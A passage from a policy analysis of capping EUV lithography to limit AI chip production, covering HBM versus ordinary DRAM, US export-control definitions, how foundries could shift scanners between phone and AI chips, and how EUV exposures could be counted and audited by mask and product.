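Because of this ratio, making AI memory under a shared cap would leave much less memory for other products. An Nvidia Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4. At a ratio of four, the same wafers could have made 1,152 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 96 iPhones with 12 gigabytes each. Rubin Ultra, a later version with about a terabyte of HBM, would displace enough memory for roughly 340 iPhones.

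The next table shows what would happen to ordinary DRAM if a cap fixed the total number of DRAM wafers at the 2026 level. It starts from HBM's share of about 9% of DRAM bits in that year.

| HBM production | Wafer ratio | Change in ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2026 | 3 | None |
| Same as in 2026 | 4 | −10% |
| Double | 3 | −30% |
| Double | 4 | −49% |

*Derived estimates. They assume that HBM and ordinary DRAM use the same number of EUV exposures per wafer, and that neither gets denser.*

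An EUV cap would cut ordinary DRAM output by a tenth even if AI companies bought no more HBM than before, though in practice denser designs and factories without EUV would make up some of the loss. A limit that applied only to HBM wafers would prevent the loss, so a regulator has good reason to want to separate HBM from ordinary DRAM.

### The legal definition of HBM

The United States already has a legal test for HBM. In December 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of HBM to China and some other countries, through a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). The rule defines HBM by its bandwidth density:

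bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's export rule, memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimeter counts as HBM, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard. Every HBM stack in production when the rule was issued exceeded that threshold. The bureau chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let chip designers use more, smaller stacks.

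| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 2,048 | 136–141 | About 15 |
| HBM2E stack, an older generation | 460 | 110 | 4.2 |
| GDDR7 chip, for graphics cards | 112 | About 168 | 0.7 |
| DDR5 chip | 16 | About 100 | 0.2 |

*The HBM figures come from SK Hynix's presentation. The GDDR7 and DDR5 rows assume a typical package and a fast chip.*

The test separates finished AI memory from ordinary memory very well. HBM4 scores about seven times the threshold, while the GDDR7 chip scores a third of it. To get an HBM4 stack under the limit without slowing it down, a manufacturer would need a package of more than 1,000 square millimetres, far too big for several to fit around a processor.

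The definition excludes HBM that is packaged with a processor, because other rules cover the processor. Smugglers have used that gap. Patel and colleagues reported in August 2025 that HBM was reaching China inside GPU packages that met the export limits, and that buyers there were removing the stacks to reuse them.

In January 2025 the bureau added a test that suits factories better. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) revised the definition of advanced DRAM that determines which factories face equipment restrictions. A DRAM chip now counts if it meets any one of these conditions:

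- Its memory cells are smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres.
- It stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre.
- It has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias.

The density condition would be a poor way to identify HBM, since SK Hynix's DDR4 chip meets it, at 0.296, and its HBM3 doesn't, at 0.16. The number of vias is a much better test, because HBM4 has more than 20,000 and most ordinary DRAM has none. Some large server memory modules also contain stacked DRAM with vias, but with far fewer per die. A regulator could check the via count on wafers as soon as the vias are in place, whereas bandwidth density is a property of the finished stack.

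The bureau's 2026 rules have focused on processors and who uses them. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) introduced a measure of a chip's total DRAM bandwidth, counting every kind of DRAM attached to it, and set a threshold of 6,500 gigabytes a second for deciding how to review export licences. The summary of the November rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists no change to the definition of HBM.

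### Switching between HBM and DDR5

A memory maker that switches a production line from DDR5 to HBM keeps its EUV scanners and most of its other machines, but it has to add equipment for etching and filling vias, grinding wafers and making bumps. Patel and colleagues call the via equipment the main bottleneck, and the industry now measures HBM capacity by how many wafers a factory can put vias in. Switching back is easier because the company can leave the added equipment idle.

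Prices determine whether a company prefers to make HBM or ordinary memory. If HBM takes three times the wafer capacity per gigabyte, it has to sell for three times as much per gigabyte to earn the same revenue per wafer, and for more to cover the cost of stacking. For HBM4, the break-even price approaches four times that of DDR5. The rise in DDR5's profit margins in early 2026 therefore gave manufacturers a reason to favor DDR5 over HBM, though Chiam and colleagues don't name any production line that a manufacturer switched.

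Contracts slow the movement of wafers between HBM and ordinary memory. By December 2025 Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026, so it couldn't simply switch those wafers to DDR5 when DDR5 prices rose. Manufacturers have a chance to change the balance when they negotiate contracts for 2027.

An exemption for "DDR5 factories" would therefore be easy to abuse. A company could buy scanners for ordinary DRAM, wait for HBM prices to recover, and then install the via equipment. An exemption for wafers would be safer, because any wafer that received vias would lose it.

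Controls on bonding equipment could also limit HBM without restricting EUV. The Korean company Hanmi had a near monopoly on the machines that bond HBM dies together. In April 2025, angry that SK Hynix had ordered from a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories. Patel and colleagues thought that within months, if not weeks, SK Hynix might have been unable to ship its main products. SK Hynix placed a small order, and the engineers returned.

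A government that controlled bonding machines could put similar pressure on HBM while barely affecting phone memory. But this choke point is weaker than ASML's because several rivals are improving their own bonding machines. If one of them succeeds, it would end the monopoly far sooner than anyone is likely to match ASML in EUV.

### AI systems that use ordinary memory

Limiting HBM would leave much of the memory in an AI data centre unrestricted. Each Vera CPU, the general-purpose processor that accompanies Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as its predecessor. This is LPDDR, the low-power type used in phones. Micron says its LPDDR server modules use a third as much power as DDR modules.

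A full rack has 36 of these CPUs and 72 GPUs, which together hold about 55 terabytes of LPDDR, as much as 4,600 iPhones, and 21 terabytes of HBM. HBM uses more wafers per terabyte, but LPDDR still accounts for 40 to 47% of the wafers needed for the rack's DRAM.

Regulators could not distinguish this memory from phone memory by testing the wafer, because the two are the same product until packaging. They would have to track sales to count it. Exempting all LPDDR would protect phone makers, but it would also exempt nearly half the memory wafers used in Nvidia's newest racks. This would weaken the cap only to a limited extent, because the GPUs in those racks also need HBM, which the cap would still cover.

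Accelerators that don't need HBM would be a worse leak. GDDR, the memory in graphics cards, is the most likely substitute, and TechTarget's *High bandwidth memory* lists some AI inference (running a trained model) among GDDR's uses. In 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, an accelerator for processing long prompts, with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7 and no HBM.

For most AI work, replacing HBM is costly because a processor has only so much edge along which to connect memory. Patel compares what fits along about 13 millimetres of it:

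- An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 gigabits a second. That comes to roughly 2.5 terabytes a second.
- DDR5 has room for 64 or 128 data lines at up to about 8 gigabits a second. That comes to 64 to 128 gigabytes a second.

HBM4 is therefore 20 to 40 times faster along the same edge. Micron rates its HBM4 at more than 2.8 terabytes a second, which slightly widens the gap.

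A language model has to read its weights from memory at each step of generating text. If it reads 100 gigabytes per step, a GPU with eight HBM4 stacks takes about 5 milliseconds, while one with DDR5 connected along the same edges of the chip would take 100 to 200. With DDR5, most of the processor would sit idle waiting for data, so the AI company would waste expensive N3 wafers to save on memory.

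In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel, the host, asked whether AI agents that work alone for hours could tolerate slower memory. Dylan Patel doubted that customers would accept it. He estimated that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus model to a quarter or a fifth by running it at half speed. Anthropic does not offer this, which he took as a sign that nobody wants a slow model.

That is good evidence about a market where companies can still buy HBM. Under a strict limit, an AI company might have to choose between slow accelerators and none. A wafer of DDR5 also holds up to four times as many gigabytes as a wafer of HBM. Some work would move to ordinary memory, though each accelerator would do much less computation. A limit on total DRAM bandwidth per accelerator wouldn't stop this, because accelerators using ordinary memory would fall below it.

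### DRAM that needs little or no EUV

Patel estimates that EUV makes up about 28% of the cost of an N3 wafer, but only between 10% and 20% of the cost of a DRAM wafer. Manufacturers can still make competitive memory, including HBM4, by patterning the finest layers repeatedly with DUV, as Micron does in its 1-beta process. Under a cap, SK Hynix and Samsung could keep older processes running or redesign some layers for DUV. They would get fewer bits per wafer, and the extra steps would need factory space, which is also scarce.

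Older types of memory, such as DDR4 and LPDDR4x, would be safest because they don't need EUV. Micron is investing in its factory in Virginia to keep supplying both, mainly for cars and industrial equipment.

China's CXMT, which makes all its DRAM without EUV, has been moving into HBM. In August 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's capacity for wafers with vias to match Micron's by the end of that year. Its first product was HBM2, which is several generations old, and even the improved version, HBM2E, has less than a quarter of HBM4's bandwidth per stack. An EUV cap would not stop CXMT from catching up, but export controls on via-making equipment might.

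Future designs will weaken the link between EUV and memory further. What matters for a cap is the number of EUV exposures per bit:

exposures per bit = EUV exposures per wafer ÷ working bits per wafer

Today's DRAM cell has an area of 6F², where F is roughly the width of the smallest features. Manufacturers plan to move to 4F², which would fit 50% more bits on a wafer. If the number of EUV layers stayed the same, EUV exposures per bit would fall by a third.

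After that, DRAM makers plan to move to 3D DRAM, which stacks many layers of cells within a single chip. One exposure could then help pattern cells on many layers at once. If a design had 32 layers and each cell took up four times as much area as today's, a wafer would hold eight times as many bits, and exposures per bit would fall by almost 90%. The stacking in HBM saves no EUV, because each die has already had its own exposures before it is stacked.

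Patel expects 3D DRAM to reduce the need for EUV overall, though he says manufacturers still plan to use EUV to make it because the layers have to line up very precisely. He thinks 3D DRAM is very likely to arrive by the end of this decade or early in the next. Memory factories would need extensive refitting with new etching and deposition machines, so the change would take years to reach most phones. Until then, a cap could still affect phone memory made with EUV.

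## Whether machines can be reserved for non-AI chips

To protect phones and PCs, a cap could let chipmakers buy extra EUV scanners that may be used only for non-AI chips. A chipmaker could obey that condition and still make more AI chips by moving its phone chips to the new scanners and using the old ones for AI. To prevent this, the rule would have to limit AI chip production on all of a company's scanners, including those it already owns.

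### How a factory assigns wafers to scanners

Factories move wafers in batches called lots, usually of 25. An N3 lot needs an EUV scanner about 20 times, with many other machines in between. According to *Hybrid ASP-based multi-objective scheduling of semiconductor manufacturing processes (Extended version)* (2023), lots keep returning to the same group of machines, and factories usually use dispatching rules to assign lots to machines. Engineers write some of these rules by hand and derive others by machine learning.

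At Patel's average of 75 wafers an hour, a scanner finishes a lot in 20 minutes. If that lot was for phones and the next is for AI accelerators, the scanner swaps the mask, loads new settings for light dose and alignment, and continues. It needs no new parts, because both products use the same N3 process.

Engineers must qualify a scanner for each family of jobs by checking that it prints them accurately enough. *A new CP-approach for a parallel machine scheduling problem with time constraints* (2019) describes factories where a machine that goes too long without running a family needs a new qualification run. A chipmaker that wanted to be able to switch its scanners between phone and AI chips could run a few lots of each on every scanner often enough to keep it qualified for both.

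### Phone wafers that become AI wafers

Chiam and colleagues give four estimates for 2026, one of which is that a quarter of phones' N3 wafers could be used to make 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs. The last two columns of the table are alternatives, because each wafer can go to only one product.

| Share of phones' N3 wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Nvidia Rubin GPUs | Extra Google TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
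| 5% | 22,000 | About 0.1 million | About 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,000 | About 0.7 million | About 1.5 million |

TSMC is already moving capacity toward the processes that AI uses. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said the company was converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm work and sharing capacity among its 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes. Wei named AI and high-performance computing when asked what was driving demand for 3 nm. 张's transcript of the October call shows both practices continuing.

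N3's growth supports this account. Figures from 정 and TechNode imply that N3 capacity grew by about a third between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The first of TSMC's additional N3 factories doesn't start volume production until 2027, so the increase must have come from existing buildings. Converted machines probably supplied part of it, along with higher productivity and any new scanners that TSMC had room for.

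OnMSFT reports that Qualcomm and MediaTek cut their 4 nm production by 20,000 to 30,000 wafers, enough for 15 to 20 million chips for cheaper phones. Citing the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, it also reports that TSMC is converting some 4 nm lines to 3 nm. AI chips take up most of TSMC's 3 nm capacity, so much of the freed capacity will probably end up printing them too. Some may go to PC processors, which AMD makes as well as accelerators. Digital Citizen's *AMD gains extra TSMC capacity as smartphone chip demand slows* reports that AMD benefited from the cuts.

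In April Wei said that TSMC does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers", which is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's claim that AI customers get priority. TSMC didn't need to favour anyone in the 4 nm case, because expensive memory had reduced demand for cheap phones and the phone chip companies gave up the wafers themselves.

TSMC's revenue is weaker evidence of a shift. Smartphones' share fell from 26% in the first quarter of 2026 to 21% in the third, while high-performance computing's rose from 61% to 68%. But smartphone revenue grew by about 5% over the same period, and high-performance computing also includes Apple's PC and tablet chips (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026, *Apple-TSMC*).

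### How an exemption for phones can expand AI

Suppose a foundry has 100 scanners and uses 40 for AI chips and 60 for phone chips. A cap freezes the total but exempts scanners reserved for phone chips, so the foundry buys 20 more and promises to use them only for that purpose.

| Scanners in use | Before | What the regulator expects | What the foundry can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanners printing AI chips | 40 | 40 | 60 |
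| Old scanners printing phone chips | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| New scanners printing phone chips | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total for AI | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Total for phones | 60 | 80 | 60 |

The foundry moves a third of its phone wafers to the new scanners and uses the 20 old scanners this frees to make AI chips. AI capacity rises by half, and phone makers gain nothing from an exemption meant for them. The foundry has still kept its promise, since an inspector who watched the new scanners all year would see only phone wafers.

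A larger exemption could free even more scanners for AI. If the foundry bought 60 exempt scanners, it could move all its phone wafers to them and use all 100 of its old ones for AI.

Something similar is happening now without an exemption. Patel says Apple used the vast majority of TSMC's 3 nm (N3) capacity in 2025 and is now moving to N2. TSMC makes N2 in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, while its main N3 site is in Tainan, so Apple's move frees scanners in Tainan for Nvidia and Google. 张 reports that TSMC expects its N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. Exempting scanners for N2 would help AI expand on N3, even though phones use most of N2 in 2026.

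Exempt scanners at one company can also free up capacity for AI chips at another. Kundojjala and colleagues consider a case where Apple moves 20% of the wafers for its basic M-series processors, used in Macs, from TSMC to Intel. They estimate that Intel would receive $630 million in revenue at $18,000 a wafer, which implies 35,000 wafers. If Intel printed these on exempt scanners and TSMC gave the same number of N3 wafers to Nvidia, Nvidia could make over 200,000 more Rubin GPUs without TSMC buying any exempt scanners.

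But moving between foundries is slow and expensive. Kundojjala and colleagues cite an estimate that leaving TSMC would have cost Apple $2 to $5 billion in redesign and requalification alone. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that adopting a new foundry's technology takes about five years. Most of the displacement in the first few years would therefore happen inside each company.

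### What slows the switch

A scanner can switch between products in minutes only if the factory already makes both. Factories running N3 often do, because phone processors, Rubin GPUs and TPUs all have finished designs and masks. This was much less true of N2 in March, when Patel said the process was suitable only for mobile chips, though AMD was trying to use it for AI. Designing a chip for a new process takes more than a year.

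Kundojjala and colleagues write that TSMC designed A16, a variant of its N2 process, for high-performance computing and that phone chips will not use it. A14, which TSMC plans to produce in volume from 2028, is meant for both phones and high-performance computing. A regulator could reasonably treat scanners used for A16 as mostly AI machines, but not those used for A14.

Moving a scanner between processes takes longer than changing its mask. According to Wccftech's *TSMC reportedly converting its 4nm node capacity into 3nm chip production lines*, TSMC expects the conversion from 4 nm to 3 nm to take 6 to 12 months, even though it can reuse most of the equipment. Converting a DRAM factory to logic would be much harder, because DRAM and logic need different machines for most of the steps between exposures. Samsung makes both and could move a scanner from a memory factory to a logic factory,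 but this would take months.

New scanners also need factory space, which is already scarce. Wei says a finished factory takes another one or two years to reach full production. If a foundry has no spare space, an exemption frees old scanners for AI only as fast as new buildings open.

Even if TSMC prints more AI wafers, it may not have enough CoWoS packaging to turn them all into accelerators. Chiam and colleagues expected the shortage to ease, but in July Wei said packaging was so scarce that it was limiting customers' growth. Customers can have some chips packaged elsewhere, and Wei welcomed Intel's competing method because it would help TSMC sell more wafers.

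HBM could be a tighter limit. Based on Chiam and colleagues' figures, the 700,000 extra Rubin GPUs would need HBM equal to about 5% of 2026 demand. The 20 scanners in the example could expose about 600,000 N3 wafers a year, over five times as many as in SemiAnalysis's 25% case. If all those wafers were used for Rubin GPUs, the GPUs would need about a quarter of a year's HBM. A foundry that acted on the exemption immediately might therefore have some AI wafers waiting for memory.

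These obstacles would make an exemption less harmful if a cap lasted only a year, but chipmakers could overcome most of them over three or four years.

### Separate factories and sealed lines

A stricter approach would keep phone and AI chips in different buildings. TSMC has set aside capacity for one customer before. In 2013 it committed $10 billion to 20 nm production for Apple, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. In 2015 Apple gave Samsung more than 60% of the next generation, which shocked TSMC's management. If a law had reserved the machines TSMC dedicated to Apple for phone companies, TSMC would have had fewer ways to fill them.

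Fab 18 in Tainan, TSMC's main N3 site, now serves many kinds of customer. It had 4 customers in 2020 and 45 in 2025, although Kundojjala and colleagues describe it as essentially "Apple's fab". Separating phone and AI chips there would mean moving products that already run well and qualifying them again elsewhere. Designating factories before they open would be cheaper. Four TSMC N3 factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan are due to start volume production in 2027 and 2028.

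A phone-only factory doesn't solve the displacement problem, though. Even if the 20 new scanners in the example stood in a separate, guarded building, the old scanners would still be free to print more AI chips. The restriction has to apply to AI chips instead. They would be legal only in named factories with a fixed number of scanners, and every other factory would be free to expand.

This would protect phone makers from being outbid for those other scanners, but it would leave more machines idle. TSMC's smartphone revenue fell by 11% in the first quarter of 2026 and another 4% in the second, then rose by 10% in the third. If wafer output moved in line with revenue, a factory that made only phone chips and was sized for demand at the end of 2025 would have had about 15% of its capacity idle by the second quarter. A shared factory can fill such gaps with AI chips.

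Leaving a scanner idle is expensive because the N3 wafers it can expose in a year are worth about $600 million at Epoch AI's estimated price, more than the machine costs. *On Scheduling a Photolithography Process Containing Cluster Tools* (2017) notes that lithography is normally one of a factory's bottlenecks, so other equipment often has to wait when scanners stop.

A sealed production line applies the same idea on a smaller scale, to a group of scanners inside a shared factory that may print only approved products. It avoids the cost of a separate building, but small groups of machines are less reliable. If one scanner in a line of five breaks down, the line loses a fifth of its capacity, while a factory that can use any of 100 scanners loses only 1%. Chiam and colleagues also report that TSMC sends some N3 layers to other factories to free up capacity. If lines were sealed, inspectors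 would have to follow those wafers between buildings or forbid the transfers.

Packaging lines are already more separated between AI and non-AI chips than scanners are. Kundojjala and colleagues report that TSMC packages Apple's phone processors at one plant and Nvidia's accelerators at others, because the two use different packaging methods. A limit on AI packaging would therefore have little effect on phones today. This separation is likely to weaken as Apple adopts 3D packaging for its largest computer chips, and AI companies could turn to other packaging suppliers.

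### A quota for the whole company

A company-wide quota would let any scanner print any chip but limit the company's total EUV exposures for AI. In the example, 40 scanners make about 24 million exposures a year. If that became the foundry's limit for AI, it could still buy 20 more scanners, but it could use the extra capacity only for non-AI chips. It could print the AI wafers on old or new machines, since only the total would count.

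The quota should be a fixed number of exposures rather than a share. If the rule allowed 40% of exposures to go to AI, a foundry with 100 scanners that bought 20 more for phones would raise its AI allowance from 40 scanners' worth to 48. Expanding its phone business would let it increase its AI output by a fifth. A fixed number also keeps the AI allowance from growing when the foundry upgrades its scanners.

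A yearly quota would waste less capacity than separate factories. TSMC could print more AI wafers in spring, when phone orders are low, and fewer in autumn. It could also send work to another scanner when one needed repairs.

The quota would still leave scanners idle in a long phone slump. If demand for phone chips in the example fell by 22%, as phone shipments did in the third quarter of 2026, and stayed there for a year, 13 of the 60 phone scanners would sit idle and the foundry could lose up to $8 billion in sales. Separate factories would have the same problem. People who want to slow AI would have to accept these losses, because using the idle scanners to make AI chips would defeat the purpose of the rule.

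The foundry would have a strong reason to use the spare scanners for products just outside the definition of an AI chip, most obviously server CPUs. Wei says AI agents are increasing demand for CPUs in data centres, and that TSMC works with customers to balance its output of CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. If the quota counted only accelerators, TSMC could use the spare scanners to make the CPUs that run alongside them. If it counted every server CPU, it would also restrict chips for ordinary websites and business software.

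The quota would have to cover every company that owns EUV scanners, including those that make no AI chips when the quota begins. It would also need a rule for shared factories. In October Wei said that TSMC was discussing the use of capacity at Musk's Terafab, and that TSMC would have to run any factory involved. If the quota applied only to machines that TSMC owned, TSMC could use Terafab's scanners to print AI chips for its customers without the exposures counting toward its limit. Counting each exposure toward the limit of the company that operates the scanner would close that gap.

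To enforce such rules, inspectors would need reliable records of what every scanner printed. With those records, governments would have much less need to limit the number of machines. A machine cap would then serve mainly as insurance against a company or country that broke the quota, since a smaller stock of scanners would limit how many AI chips it could make before others responded.

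## Counting EUV use by mask and by product

Chipmakers already keep most of the records that inspectors would need to enforce a quota on AI exposures, because engineers use them to trace faulty chips to the machine that caused the fault. It is harder to decide which masks count as AI masks and to make sure the chipmaker hasn't altered the records.

### From design file to packaged chip

Every exposure uses one mask, so the mask is the natural thing to label. A chip designer sends the foundry a file with the layout of every layer, and a mask shop writes each layer onto its own mask. A phone processor on N3 needs about 20 EUV masks.

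Each mask has an identifier, and factory software tracks it. *Reticle Management Silent Guardian of Semiconductor Yield*, from camLine, describes a commercial program that follows masks in real time and exchanges data with mask storage, lithography machines and the manufacturing execution system, the software that directs wafers around the factory. A mask database can also store which machine used a mask, on which wafers and with what settings. Factories have a reason to count each mask's use, because repeated exposure slowly clouds some masks. Engineers have designed software that adds up the wafers, the shots per wafer and the light dose for each mask.

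According to Cimetrix, a factory software supplier, the manufacturing execution system can list, in order, the equipment each wafer passed through during its three months in the factory. Most manufacturers also record which wafer each finished chip came from. yieldWerx's *Semiconductor Traceability Using Lot Genealogy For Multi-Chip Modules* describes an identifier inside the chip or on its package that contains the chip's lot, wafer number and position on the wafer.

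| Link | Does a record exist today? |
|---|---|
| Design file to set of masks | Yes, because the mask shop works from the file |
| Mask to scanner job | Yes, in mask-tracking software |
| Scanner job to wafer | Yes, in the manufacturing execution system |
| Wafer to packaged chip | Usually |
| Design to "AI" or "not AI" | No |
| Exposures per product, checked by an outsider | No public example |

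Three of these sources sell the software they describe, so they may overstate how widely factories use it. But leading chipmakers also have to combine mask and wafer data to find defects. *Comprehensive EUV fab data management solution bridging reticle and wafer inspections* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for EUV.

ASML might hold a second copy of some of this information. ASML (2026) says its systems generate terabytes of data, including error logs, but doesn't mention a count of exposures by mask. An independent copy would be valuable because the chipmaker controls all the other records.

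### Scanner time for each product

With these records, an inspector could calculate how much scanner time a product used:

scanner time = sum over the product's EUV layers of (wafers exposed ÷ wafers per hour for that layer)

If scanners print every layer at the same speed, a product's share of scanner time equals its share of exposures. Suppose a company prints three products in a month.

| Product | Wafers | EUV layers | Exposures | Share of wafers | Share of exposures |
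|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processors | 10,000 | 20 | 200,000 | 22% | 44% |
| AI accelerators | 5,000 | 20 | 100,000 | 11% | 22% |
| DRAM | 30,000 | 5 | 150,000 | 67% | 33% |
| Total | 45,000 | | 450,000 | | |

A regulator who counted wafers would understate AI's use of EUV by half. At 75 wafers an hour, the month's work takes 6,000 scanner hours, and AI accounts for 1,333 of them.

Scanner speeds differ in practice because some layers need more light. If the AI layers ran at 60 wafers an hour and everything else at 75, AI would account for 22% of the exposures but 26% of the scanner time.

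A quota could count either scanner hours or exposures. Exposures are easier to check because they are whole numbers, and a faster scanner doesn't let a company make more AI chips under an exposure quota. But a chipmaker could replace two exposures with one that takes twice as long, using half as much of its quota for the same scanner time. A regulator could limit this by also recording hours and adjusting the quota when a new process needs fewer exposures.

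### Repeated, shared and unsold wafers

Some exposures don't produce a layer of a finished product. If the pattern in the photoresist is misaligned, the factory strips the resist and exposes the wafer again. Both exposures should count toward the product, since both used the scanner. If repeats didn't count, a company could label ordinary AI exposures as repeats. An inspector who worked backwards from finished wafers would miss repeats, but the scanner's log would record them.

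Test wafers need two rules. A trial run of a new accelerator uses that accelerator's masks, so it should count as AI. Wafers used only to check the scanner's focus or alignment belong to no product. A regulator could put them in a separate account with a ceiling, because an unlimited account would be an obvious place to hide production.

Several designs can share one mask, especially in early trial runs, when small customers split the cost. The simplest way to count these exposures is to divide each one by area. If an AI design takes up 40% of the printed area, 40% of each exposure counts as AI.

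Chiplets, small dies that a manufacturer combines in one package, are harder to count. A company can use the same CPU chiplet, made with the same mask, in desktop PCs and in servers that run AI. The foundry may not know the split until packaging, weeks or months after the exposures. It could record these wafers as unassigned and classify them when it packages them. It would also need a deadline, say six months, after which unassigned wafers count as AI. Otherwise, a company close to its limit could leave wafers unassigned indefinitely.

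When memory makers print a wafer of LPDDR, they often don't know whether it will go into phones or AI servers. AI's share of exposures is 22% if none of the DRAM in the example goes to AI, 33% if a third of it does, and 56% if all of it does. Regulators could base a provisional split on the previous year's sales and correct it once the memory maker had sold the chips, but they would then discover an overrun only after the exposures had taken place.

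### Which masks count as AI

An inspector can't learn much from a single mask, because it carries only one layer of lines or holes. To classify a product, the inspector needs the whole set of masks or the design file, and tests that distinguish AI chips from other chips. Three physical features would be useful for this.

| Feature | Typical AI accelerator | Typical phone processor | How a designer could avoid the test |
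|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix units | Large repeated blocks over much of the die | A small block for the phone's AI functions | Use more general circuits that multiply matrices less efficiently |
| HBM interface | Thousands of closely spaced contacts along the edges | None | Put the interface on a separate chiplet, or use GDDR |
| Die size | Often most of the 858 mm² that a scanner prints in one shot | Around 100 mm² | Split the processor into several smaller dies |

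The HBM interface is the best single test, because the processor needs a contact for every data line in every stack, and that many contacts are hard to disguise. Die size is the easiest to check, since an inspector could measure it with a ruler. Checking matrix units requires an expert who can read the design, and a judgement about how many are too many.

A reasonable rule would classify a design as AI if it has an HBM interface or is a large die with much of its area devoted to matrix units. This would classify Nvidia's main accelerators and ordinary phone processors correctly. It would be less accurate for large PC processors and for graphics processors sold to both gamers and data centres. Performance thresholds for finished chips have the same problem with these products.

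Errors matter more when the non-AI category is large. If the rule wrongly counted a tenth of the phone wafers in the example as AI, it would add 20,000 exposures to AI's 100,000. The company would then have to cut its real AI production by a fifth to stay within a quota of 100,000.

Designers would also adapt, perhaps by moving the HBM interface to a chiplet made without EUV and dividing the rest of the design among dies of 150 square millimetres, none of which looks much like an accelerator. To catch this, the regulator would have to classify the whole package and apply that classification to the masks for every die in it.

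### The American rule for foundries

The United States already makes foundries sort chips in roughly this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its due-diligence rule in January 2025 because customers, including shell companies, could understate the performance of AI chips they ordered for China. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) confirms that the rule was still in effect this year.

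The rule presumes that any logic chip made with a 16/14 nm process or finer is a data-centre chip subject to the strictest controls. A foundry that wants to export one can overcome the presumption in any of three ways:

- The designer is on an approved list, or is an "authorized" company from Taiwan or certain other countries whose orders the foundry reports to the bureau.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
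- An approved packaging company makes the same attestation.

The foundry doesn't have to count transistors. It multiplies the number that its process can fit in a square millimetre by the area of the die:

approximate transistor count = transistors per mm² × die area in mm²

This is a good method for exposure accounting because the foundry can apply it without opening the customer's design file. The bureau found that contracts may forbid foundries to analyse those files, and that performance is hard to judge from them.

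If a 3 nm process fits about 200 million transistors in a square millimetre, a 100-square-millimetre phone processor has 20 billion by this formula and an 800-square-millimetre accelerator has 160 billion. A chip would reach the 30 billion threshold at 150 square millimetres, so many phone processors would stay below it, while large PC processors would exceed it. With a process that fits 300 million per square millimetre, a phone processor of the same size would reach 30 billion. A fixed threshold would therefore start to affect phone processors as processes improved, which is a good reason for the later increases.

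The bureau also set one threshold too high. Its earlier guidance treated a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign, but it later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die just below the threshold and have another company combine it with others. The 2025 rule addresses this by counting all the transistors in the final package.

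The rule's main weakness as a model for a cap is its list of trusted designers. The 33 companies on the original list include Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon, as well as Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek. Foundries can rely on these companies' own statements about their chips, so most of the world's AI wafers don't have to pass the transistor test. That is sensible if the aim is to catch shell companies. Under a quota, however, these designers would have the most to gain from a favourable classification, so the regulator would have to check their chips too.

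Foundries already send the bureau a quarterly report for authorized designers, listing the relevant products and the quantities sold. A quota would need similar reports for all designers that also include the number of EUV exposures.

The approval process has been slow. Authorized designers had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approved status if they wanted to keep their exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December, partly to give the bureau more time to process applications. The bureau expected the extension to add only 20 approved designers. Classifying every new EUV mask set would take more work, so an agency would need a bigger technical staff or have to accept most classifications without checking them.

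Another American rule concerns factory capacity. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The exporter must certify that making the chips won't divert global foundry capacity from similar or better products for American users. A certificate is much weaker than an audit, but it means exporters must already make claims about who loses capacity when a foundry makes a given chip. Exposure accounting would provide evidence for those claims.

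### Metering light and accounting for uranium

Chipmakers already let a supplier monitor how they use some lithography equipment. Cymer, which makes light sources for DUV scanners and now belongs to ASML, introduced a service contract called OnPulse in 2007. *OnPulse Support Service* (2007) describes round-the-clock remote monitoring, with Cymer's engineers tuning and maintaining the sources. By 2015, customers' costs under the contract scaled directly with wafer production, according to Photonics Online (2015). An add-on called SmartPulse let chipmakers monitor the light source for each printed rectangle.

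Cymer's customers accepted outside monitoring of their light sources as part of an ordinary service contract, without a treaty, which is encouraging for a cap on total EUV use. Such monitoring is less helpful for dividing that use among products, because a light source fires the same kind of pulses whichever mask is in the scanner. To count use by product, an EUV meter would have to combine the pulse count with the mask's identifier.

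The accounting system for nuclear material has been tested by cheating more than any other. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that countries declare how much material they have and where it is. International inspectors then take measurements, compare buildings with their declared layouts and install surveillance equipment. Baker found no case in which a country had tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, though Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. The serious failures involved undeclared facilities.

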